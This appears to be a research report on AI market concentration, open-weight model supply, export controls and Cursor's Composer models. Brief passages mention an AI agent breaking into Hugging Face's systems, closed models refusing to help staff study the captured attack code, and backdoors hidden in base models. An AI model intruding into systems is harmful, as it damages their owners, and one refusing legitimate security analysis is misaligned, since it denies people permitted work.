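Frontier developers' share of business spending grew even as use of open models increased. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses' annual spending on using AI rose from $33 billion in 2025 to $177 billion by September 2026, and that frontier developers' share rose from 50 to 69 per cent. Their income from this spending therefore rose from about $16.5 billion to $122 billion.

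Everyone else's share of the market fell, but the market grew so much that their income also rose, from about $16.5 billion to $55 billion. Coding tools are an extreme case. Sales by companies other than the frontier developers nearly tripled to $10 billion, but their share of the market fell from almost 80 per cent to under 30 because sales of frontier developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion.

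Coding and general chatbots make up 76 per cent of the $77.3 billion that Menlo Ventures counts as spending on applications. Healthcare is one of the largest remaining categories, and independent companies sold only $3.7 billion of AI applications there. So far, the professional fields where companies are adapting models account for a fairly small part of frontier developers' market. Adapted models could take over much of the work in those fields without much effect on the total.

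Ramp provides company cards and spending software, so it can see what American businesses pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Businesses in the top 1 per cent spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business spends $16.32. Most of the heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital.

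These customers matter a great deal for bargaining. They have enough work to spread out the fixed cost of adapting a model, and many employ people who could do it. Losing a few hundred of them would cost a frontier developer far more revenue than losing thousands of ordinary customers. But engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and software engineering is open-ended work, the kind for which customers have been most willing to pay for the strongest model. The four leading families of closed models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5 per cent of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

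Customer service may become a better market for cheaper models. Its share of the spending Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian expects this work to go to fast, inexpensive models, though these need not be open. OpenAI already competes in the low-price part of the market. In July, the average price of its tokens on Vercel's gateway fell to 58 per cent of the June level, because most of the extra volume went to its small GPT-5-Nano model.

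### The HHI in tokens and in dollars

Vercel's July figures can be used to compare the same market's HHI by tokens and by spending. Anthropic had 29.8 per cent of tokens, DeepSeek about 25, OpenAI 12.8 and Google 10.7. The squares of those four shares add up to roughly 1,790. No other developer had a larger share than Google, so the remaining 21.7 per cent can add at most about 230 points.

Anthropic's 65.1 per cent share of spending contributes 4,238 points. The next three frontier developers had about 24 per cent between them, which adds between 190 and 570 points, depending on each one's share. The rest adds very little.

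According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models rose from 40 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2026. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 per cent, and Google's fell from 21 to 9 per cent. The last column of the table is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI.

| Source and date | Measured in | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
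|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, July 2026 | Tokens | 1,790 to 2,020 | 5.0 to 5.6 |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Spending at list prices | 4,450 to 4,860 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Spending | 2,770 to 2,910 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Spending | 4,070 to 4,090 | about 2.4 |

The market is close to the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market when measured by tokens, and far above it when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures' figures show that spending has become much more concentrated in a year.

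Surveys disagree about which company leads. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another venture capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56 per cent of large companies' spending. It appears to cover an earlier period than Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures, but Menlo Ventures put OpenAI at only 27 per cent even in 2025. The two surveys may count different kinds of spending. There is less doubt that spending is concentrated, because a 56 per cent share alone puts the concentration index above 3,100.

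A spending index also leaves out free models that companies run on their own machines, which matters for specialisation. Suppose two closed developers have 60 and 40 per cent of spending, which gives an HHI of 5,200. If all the second developer's customers switched to free models, the index would rise to 10,000 even though customers had become more independent. Nobody knows how much of the recent rise comes from such switching. However, switching of this kind would not increase the first developer's revenue, and frontier developers' revenue has grown enormously.

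A market-wide index can also hide concentration within particular uses. Demirer and colleagues calculated the HHI of tokens on OpenRouter for several uses in 2025. Programming, health and marketing each had an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation approached 8,000, roughly the HHI of a market with two firms, one of which has almost 90 per cent of it. The index for all uses together was much lower because different developers led in different uses. Demirer and colleagues caution that these categories are not necessarily separate markets in the legal sense, and a developer with most of the translation work may have little power over its price if customers can easily switch.

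### How easily customers switch

Customers on gateways switch models. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens on Vercel's gateway in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and three in five changed at least a quarter. In July, 81 per cent of tokens ran on models that had not been available there six months earlier. By November, the half-life of a model on the gateway was six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026).

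That pace is awkward for a company that adapts its own model. Harvey spent two months training Tenet, which is longer than the half-life of a general model on Vercel's gateway.

The lead passes between developers as well as between models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. On Vercel's gateway, Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40 per cent in April 2026 to under 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1 per cent to a quarter. The investor Tunguz describes similar turnover among developers of open models on OpenRouter, where DeepSeek lost its early lead to MiniMax and Kimi before newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the order again.

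A new model often replaces an older one from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost exactly as much as usage of the new model rose. OpenAI's and Google's models lost very little usage. Users can therefore switch models often while largely staying with the same developer.

Demirer and colleagues found less switching among companies using Azure. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of them used a single model in any given month, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several still relied on one for more than 90 per cent of their usage, so they seem to have been experimenting with the others. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at that time came from OpenAI, so the data are weak evidence of how loyal companies are to particular developers.

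Ramp's payment records are more helpful on that point. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of its business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI at all. The overlap must be at least

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 per cent

so at least half of the businesses that paid for AI paid both companies. Some may have bought one developer's chatbot for the office and the other's coding tool for engineers. Even so, a business with two accounts is in a better position to bargain than one with a single supplier. Very large users spread their work further, and Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads on its gateway use more than 30 different models on average.

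Anthropic's pricing is the strongest evidence against the commodity argument. In July, the average Anthropic token on Vercel's gateway cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from everyone else, up from 3.4 times in June. Changing supplier there takes one line of code, so technical lock-in can't explain the premium. Customers evidently thought that Anthropic's models did some work that cheaper ones could not, or at least did not want to risk trying the cheaper ones. A premium like this lasts only as long as the advantage in quality does. Gateway data also probably overstate how easily customers in general switch, because companies that want to switch easily are the most likely to use gateways.

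### More developers and lower prices

According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, published in June 2026, the number of developers making language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

The OECD also counts developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model performs better for the same price or less. The number of developers with a model there rose from two to eight over three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. A model can be on the frontier because it is very cheap, so the eight developers may not all be able to build the strongest general models. The count also gives a tiny start-up the same weight as Google, which is why the market looks much more competitive by this measure than by spending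 shares.

Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Other measures differ widely. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model with roughly GPT-4's ability cost about a thousandth as much after two years, while the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed fairly flat through 2025. These results are consistent because customers spent their savings on better models. A company with a fixed task benefits fully from falling prices, while one that always buys the newest model may hardly benefit.

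Even a fixed task can become more expensive if a company gives it to an agent. The OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task, so bills can rise even as the price per token falls. On Vercel's gateway in July, the average price per token fell by 13.6 per cent, but customers bought 59 per cent more tokens and spent 37 per cent more.

The OECD still regards the market for models as highly oligopolistic, though its few large firms face real pressure from new ones. It expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because a few companies control the chips and cloud services that developers need. It shares Korinek and Vipra's concerns about vertical integration, feedback loops and selective early access to the strongest models. It also says that rising energy costs and supply disruptions may favour large integrated companies that own their computing.

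The OECD accepts that open models reduce some of these risks, but it warns that shared open standards can also draw customers into a leading company's tools and services and so strengthen its position.

### Adapted models in the figures

None of these sources separates adapted models from unadapted ones, so they cannot show that specialisation caused a rise in open models' share of a gateway's tokens. The most likely explanation for such a rise is that customers are using cheap general models without adapting them. A model that a company has trained for its own use will usually not appear on a public gateway.

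Gateway figures also leave out most subscriptions, such as office workers' ChatGPT accounts. Nearly all of that usage goes to closed developers, so omitting it makes the open share of total usage look too high. The figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, which makes the open share look too low. Nobody has good enough data to say which omission has the larger effect.

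A rare figure for adapted models comes from Fireworks, the company that helped Harvey train Tenet. At its first conference, in autumn 2026, it announced that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models, over twice as many as in the summer, as Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports. Over a week, that comes to

40 × 7 = 280 trillion tokens

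which is more than double the weekly agent traffic on OpenRouter. One specialised host was therefore handling more work on adapted models than all the agents on the best-known public gateway were sending to models of every kind.

The comparison is crude because the two companies may not count repeated text in the same way, and "customised" could cover anything from a small LoRA correction to months of retraining. Fireworks also has an interest in reporting impressive growth, and Lambert describes all the available measurements of open-model use as very imprecise. Still, the figure is large enough to show that adapted models are more than a curiosity. It doesn't include the number of customers, and a few large software companies could account for most of the volume. It also doesn't include prices, so adapted models' share of AI revenue remains unknown.

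## Who supplies the base models and the computing

A company that adapts an open-weight model no longer has to buy from a frontier developer, but it still relies on others for the base model and the chips. Thomson, Tenet and both of Bridgewater's models began as Chinese open-weight models. If most companies make the same choice, their independence from OpenAI and Anthropic depends on a few Chinese developers continuing to publish weights.

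### The download records

Most developers publish their open models on Hugging Face, so its records are the best evidence of who supplies base models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the site's weekly history from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted one download per user per day. For most comparisons they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

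Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of model downloads. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was then released, and thousands of people began training small add-ons for it. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 per cent to more than half, and the three American companies' share had become marginal by 2025. Concentration began to rise again that year. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen took 14 per cent of downloads. Chinese developers took 17.1 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers.

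The 14 per cent probably understates reliance on those two developers, because downloads count towards whoever uploaded the file. The uploader with the most downloads that year, at 16.4 per cent, was a community account that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. The data also mix language models with image, speech and search models. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the model Thomson Reuters started from.

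Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked only language models, about 1,500 of them. China passed the United States in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 it led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Which developer leads depends on the measure:

| Measure | Date | Leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads since November 2023 | March 2026 | Qwen | 46% |
| Downloads of models with over 250 billion parameters | March 2026 | DeepSeek | 47% |
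| New derivatives (models adapted from another) | February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31% |

Qwen's share of new derivatives had been 1 per cent in January 2024. Meta's Llama peaked at 44 per cent that August and has since fallen to 11. Those two shares alone give an HHI of

69² + 11² = 4,882

which is slightly above the range for spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026. By this measure, the supply of free base models is at least as concentrated as the sale of access to mostly closed ones. February was an unusually good month for Qwen, because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but Lambert and Brand put its share at 40 per cent or more from May 2025 onwards.

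Here, though, the danger of a high HHI for developers who adapt models is that Alibaba will stop releasing new ones, not that it will raise prices. It can't charge more for a model that people have already downloaded for free.

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the site, 2.6 times Meta's total. Google came second with 82,506. From January to July, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, so at least a quarter of the Qwen total was less than seven months old. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The two counts evidently follow different rules, and Hugging Face has less reason than Alibaba to choose rules that raise the number.

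### Why downloads and derivatives are not use

A download is only a request for a model's files, so download counts can misrepresent how much a model is used. Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM, a program for running models, automatically fetches a small, obsolete Meta model every time its developers test a change. A company, by contrast, can download a model once and serve a million customers with it. According to the AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the summer report, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads ever made from the site, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. Download counts therefore barely reflect the very large models that Harvey and Thomson Reuters adapted.

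Counts of derivatives are a better guide to which models people build on, but many derivatives involve no training. Hugging Face found 28,531 copies of Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If the total includes these copies, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Lambert and Brand exclude them. Most derivatives probably have few users, since 85.6 per cent of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A bank that trains a valuable model on its own records also has good reason not to publish it. The counts therefore reflect the habits of researchers, hobbyists and start-ups much better than those of large companies.

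In August 2026, Mozilla found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open and Chinese. But no single Chinese developer has a secure lead there. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens fell from 75.6 per cent in June 2025 to 31.1 per cent in January 2026, while Xiaomi, a phone maker, rose from zero to 27.2 per cent within weeks of releasing a new model. There is strong evidence of dependence on China as a whole but much weaker evidence of dependence on any one company, except among people who adapt small models, who usually choose Qwen. Dependence on one country still matters, because its government can restrict all of the country's developers at once.

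### What a downloaded copy protects against

Having a copy of a model's weights protects the owner against price rises. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of output on its own service to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. Mozilla records this as the first list-price increase by an open developer. Customers who could run the weights themselves or find another host did not have to pay the higher price.

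Having a copy of a model also protects a company against losing access. Rai reports that an American export ban briefly stopped companies outside the United States from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Such a ban cannot delete a model file from a company's own machines. A copy can also help when closed models refuse a task. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff wanted to study the captured attack code. The closed models they tried refused to help, according to The AI Wire, so they used the open model GLM-5.2 on their own hardware.

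The protection has limits. A government can forbid companies to use a model they already hold, and a regulated bank would have to obey. Nor does a copy come with a successor. Suppose all open releases stopped when open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, as Mozilla estimates. A year later the newest open model would be 16.4 months behind. If the length of task that closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, closed models could then handle tasks

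2^(16.4 / 5.5) ≈ 8

times as long, compared with 1.74 times at the start. An insurer sorting the same claims forms every day might not care. A software company would find that its fallback had become nearly useless for large projects, and its closed supplier could charge accordingly.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date. Retrieval can supply a new statute or drug warning, but a model that learned to write code for an old version of a system will tend to keep writing for that version.

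Hidden flaws are harder to guard against because nobody can inspect billions of parameters and list everything a model will do. Training could leave a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, and ordinary testing would probably miss it. Thomson Reuters made its base model more politically neutral, but it knew what to test for. A company can't do the same for a fault it hasn't thought of, and a fault in a popular base model could pass to thousands of models built on it.

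Knowing the training data would help, but developers now disclose less of it. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads up to 2022, but about 39 per cent in 2025. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source AI.

### How the supply could shrink

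The simplest threat is that developers stop publishing their models' weights. Alderson notes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba has increasingly released new models first, or only, through its paid service. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. A developer can keep its largest models closed while giving away small ones. That would leave most of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives unaffected but hurt companies such as Thomson Reuters that adapt very large models in depth.

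Alderson compares open models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to cut prices on old treatments and earn their profits from new ones. The comparison is apt, but a drug patent expires on a known date, after which any manufacturer can copy the drug. Nobody can copy a closed model's weights unless its developer publishes them.

Licences are a milder threat. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Few law firms or insurers would reach either threshold. Alderson sees licence terms generally becoming stricter, except DeepSeek's. New terms normally apply only to new models, so a company can usually keep using its existing copy under the old terms.

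Closed developers can also make it harder for open ones to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and stricter enforcement would deprive open developers of a cheap source of training data. How much that would slow them is uncertain. Alderson points out that such training needs a strong base model, so a developer that relies on it must already be able to do much of the work of building a model.

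American chip controls may have a larger effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting abroad the Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

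When releases are further apart, adapters work from older base models. A developer's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Losing access could therefore add about three months to the average capability lag, if Moonshot stayed the leading open developer and no rival released models in the gaps. The rule's effect may be smaller, because licences could still be granted and developers can find more efficient methods.

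Washington could also restrict the models themselves. In the summer of 2026, American officials debated banning Chinese open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Beijing was considering limits on the models' availability abroad, and the Trivium China Podcast described both governments as putting pressure on the same supply.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing published its proposal on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. A Chinese magazine article, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

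- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, the base model for Harvey's Tenet, passes the second threshold, and so does Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls short of it but ranks in the top ten. Separate provisions cover models of any size trained on data that China considers important to national security.

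China's export controls are generous towards open releases. The notice from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so a company can keep using Chinese weights it has downloaded. For future open releases, the state news agency Xinhua reports that the ministry promises near-automatic licences, granted more or less on filing (谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The controls don't cover selling access over the internet, but they do cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, so a company that wants private early access to an unreleased Chinese model would face more difficulty than one that waits for the public release.

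Until the final list takes effect, developers must register before they license a listed technology for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and then completed open releases, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media. The account has an interest in reassuring foreign users, but anyone can easily check the releases.

As it stands, the draft would not cut off the supply, but it would let Beijing do so later by refusing licences that would at first be granted automatically. The top-ten condition is particularly important because its threshold rises as models improve, so it will always cover the strongest open models, which are the ones companies most want to adapt. According to a July Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about going further and limiting overseas access to the most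 advanced Chinese models.

### Suppliers outside China

A company that wants to avoid these risks has more alternatives than it did a year ago. Meta and Nvidia both published new open models in the summer of 2026, although Meta had released its first Muse Spark model without weights. On 14 July, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 952 billion parameters (lvwerra (2026), in *Four weeks of open weights*). The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

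In general ability, Ergo, the leading American open model, is still about 84 days of progress behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese one, on Raschka's December figures. The order can be different in particular fields. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored almost twice as high as Kimi K3 on Vals AI's version of Harvey's legal benchmark, so a law firm worried about China might find that the American model suits it better anyway.

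Adoption has been slower. Lambert and Brand count about 56 million downloads for all the newer American entrants by March 2026, compared with 942 million for Qwen. The comparison favours Qwen, because its count starts in 2023 and the American count starts in August 2025. Among larger models, American releases have done very well. Six months after its release, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model of similar size had at the same age. People who adapt models will evidently use a good American one when it is available.

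The publisher's nationality can also be a misleading guide to a model's origin. The AI Wire reports that most American models with more than 100 billion parameters released in 2026 were built on Chinese models. A company that downloads one of these has an American supplier but inherits whatever the Chinese training left in the weights. If the Chinese releases stopped, many of these American models would have no successors either.

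Changing base models is expensive but feasible, as Thomson Reuters has shown by doing it repeatedly. A company that loses a supplier but has kept its training documents, tests and marking schemes faces a few months' work and ends up with a somewhat weaker model, while a company that has kept only the finished weights would have to start again.

### Chips and clouds

Whoever supplies the base model, it will probably run on Nvidia's chips. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* contrasts China's lead in downloads with Nvidia's continuing dominance of hardware. Nvidia's profit margin suggests that it has power over price. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, it earned $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua, or 56 cents of every dollar. Some of that margin reflects a chip shortage that could ease, but for now adapters are saving on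 model fees and not on hardware.

A model's weights can be used on different makes of chip. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of developers who convert popular models into other formats and compress them to run on cheaper equipment. Three such groups accounted for more than 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. Their work makes it easier to switch hardware for inference. Training is harder to move because much of its software is written and tuned for Nvidia's chips.

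A company can also buy its own machines, but the models they can run are somewhat weaker. In September 2026 the best open model that Mozilla could fit on a single server scored ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis' main index, and the best that fitted on a single GPU scored 23 points below. For a narrow task, adapting the model may make up the difference. Running the strongest open models takes more equipment than most firms own, so they rent it.

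Three companies hold about 63 per cent of the cloud market, the figure Sofi gives. Even if their shares were equal, they would contribute

3 × 21² = 1,323

points to the HHI, and unequal shares would contribute more. The market is therefore at least moderately concentrated. Customers of open models have more choice than this suggests, since many hosts offer each of the popular ones, as Demirer and colleagues found. Changing hosts for an unadapted model is nearly as simple as changing the address to which software sends its requests. But many hosts rent their machines from someone else, so a long list of hosts can conceal a short list of owners.

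Switching providers is harder once a company has its data, security approvals and tools on one cloud. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Respondents' most common difficulty was the cost of computing, at 27 per cent, followed by security and compliance at 26 per cent. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. For many companies, the obstacle to leaving a closed developer is running another model rather than finding one that is good enough.

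Gateways, the services that connect customers to hosts, are also changing owners. In August 2026 Stripe, a payments company, agreed to buy one of them, OpenRouter. The purchase would give Stripe some influence over which suppliers get the work, but less control than owning the chips would, because customers can bypass a gateway and deal directly with a host.

### Hosted training

A company that rents a training service adds another supplier, and how easily it can leave depends on what it can take with it. Tinker, Together AI and Fireworks all train public base models. A company that has adapted Qwen with LoRA on one of them can download the correction and run it on any host that offers the same version of Qwen. To train again elsewhere, it would have to rewrite some of its training program and check that the new service gave the same results, which might take an engineer a few weeks.

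Several training vendors now also publish base models. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling with support for Tinker, its own training service. Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, which Rai counts among its advantages over rivals. The AI Wire reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 open models in 2026, more than any other companies, to show off their chips.

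These companies can afford to give weights away because they earn money from the products that run them. The supply of open models is therefore less fragile than if it depended on selling them, but each company also has a reason to make its models work best with its own products. Amazon is the most complete example, with its own chips, cloud, training service and closed Nova models, and now Ergo. A customer that adapts Ergo on Amazon's cloud can take the weights to a competitor, but leaving would be much harder for one that adapts Nova.

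## What happened to companies that specialised

Cursor sells a code editor in which AI models write and change software. It began by reselling frontier developers' models, then built its own by adapting an open-weight model. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. Few companies have specialised further or published more about their methods, so Cursor's history is a good test of who ends up with the gains from specialising.

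### Cursor as a customer

Cursor sold access to other developers' models long before it trained its own, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The business grew quickly, but Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, reported that its gross margins were negative, meaning that serving customers cost more than they paid. Cursor also relied heavily on models from Anthropic, its fiercest competitor.

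The Information names Cursor as an example of a start-up that records part of its inference bill as marketing, so its reported margins should be read with care. If a company earns $100 and spends $90 on inference, recording $30 of that spending as marketing raises its gross margin from 10 to 40 per cent but leaves its overall profit or loss unchanged.

Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, was hard to compete with on price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* cites a Forbes report on an internal Cursor analysis, which found that a $200 monthly subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing. A year later, the figure was about $5,000, according to someone who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending. Most subscribers presumably use much less, and the first estimate comes from a competitor, but a company that buys Anthropic's models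 at the normal price can't match that offer for long. Cursor also subsidised its individual subscribers, though less heavily.

Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved to Claude Code "en masse" between late 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Cursor needed a model that cost less to run and that no competitor controlled.

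### How Cursor made Composer 2

Cursor released its first coding model, Composer, in late 2025. Cursor says the next version, Composer 1.5, used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Composer 2, released in March 2026, added continued pre-training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method in unusual detail.

The team compared candidate base models on programming knowledge, running cost and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It then continued pre-training the model on a large dataset made up mostly of code.

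To check that this stage was worthwhile, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. This is evidence that the two kinds of training complement each other, although it comes from only three versions of one small model.

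For reinforcement learning, Composer 2 practised on coding tasks in replicas of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' sessions use. The reward depended mainly on whether the code worked, with further rewards for style and a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, while k and q set the shape of the curve. For example, if k is 1 and q is 2, the penalty is x / (1 + x). The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the tenth adds less than 0.01. Training therefore discourages wasted effort on a simple edit but barely penalises an extra step in a task that takes hundreds.

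### What the tests found

Cursor tested Composer 2 on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its engineers' work. The median CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing tests, and its instructions are much shorter. Where the table gives two scores, the first is Cursor's own measurement and the second is the one the model's developer reported. The exception is Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where the first score comes from the official leaderboard.

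| | Kimi K2.5 (base) | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs) | 65.1 / 73.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 / 50.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over its base model on Cursor's own test. On Terminal-Bench it gained 11 to 14 points, depending on which score for the base model is right. On SWE-bench Multilingual it gained between 1 and 9 points, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls the two models' performance there similar. The gains were largest where the test most resembled the training. Part of the 25 points probably reflects practice with Cursor's tools rather than better programming ability, though that practice still matters to Cursor's customers.

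Cursor argues that its private tasks cannot have leaked into any model's training data, but this safeguard later failed for a different model, Grok 4.5. *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that Cursor accidentally trained the model on an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, and it leaves CursorBench out of the model's results.

Cursor made the next version, Composer 2.5, from the same base with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. On Artificial Analysis' independent index of coding agents, it scored 63 in Cursor's software. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's Codex, both at their highest effort settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Opus 4.7 cost $4.14. Opus would cost less at a lower effort setting, but at that setting it scored below Composer 2.5.

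Composer 2.5 also beat both rivals when those models ran inside Cursor's software. So the frontier models owed some of their lead to Claude Code and Codex, the products their developers had built around them. Cursor had gained a similar advantage by training its model inside its own product. It also used customers' reactions as a reward signal and, according to its Composer page, released improved versions several times a day.

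### How much of Composer was Cursor's

When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. It confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

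For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts Cursor's own share of the computing at 85 per cent. Dividing Cursor's share by the base's share shows how much training Cursor added:

Composer 2: 75 / 25 = 3 times the base model's computing

Composer 2.5: 85 / 15 = 5.7 times

These figures are far beyond what most people mean by fine-tuning. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, under European rules a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible for the new version as its provider only if the change is significant, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing used to train the original. Composer 2 would exceed that threshold nine times over, but The Next Web expects Harvey's Tenet to fall well below it.

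Cursor's three-quarters share of the computing behind Composer 2 understates its dependence on Moonshot. Cursor would have needed a third more computing to repeat Kimi's final training run, but that excludes the experiments Moonshot had paid for to learn how to train Kimi. At the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, total research computing cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. The share of computing also doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's ability came from Cursor's training. Kimi could solve over a third of CursorBench before Cursor began.

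### The sale to SpaceX

In April 2026 Cursor said it wanted to train much larger models but had been "bottlenecked by compute". It agreed to use the data centres of xAI, now part of SpaceX. The agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. SpaceX chose to buy. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) reports that SpaceX paid entirely in shares and that Cursor's annualised revenue was about $2.6 billion, so the price was roughly 23 times revenue.

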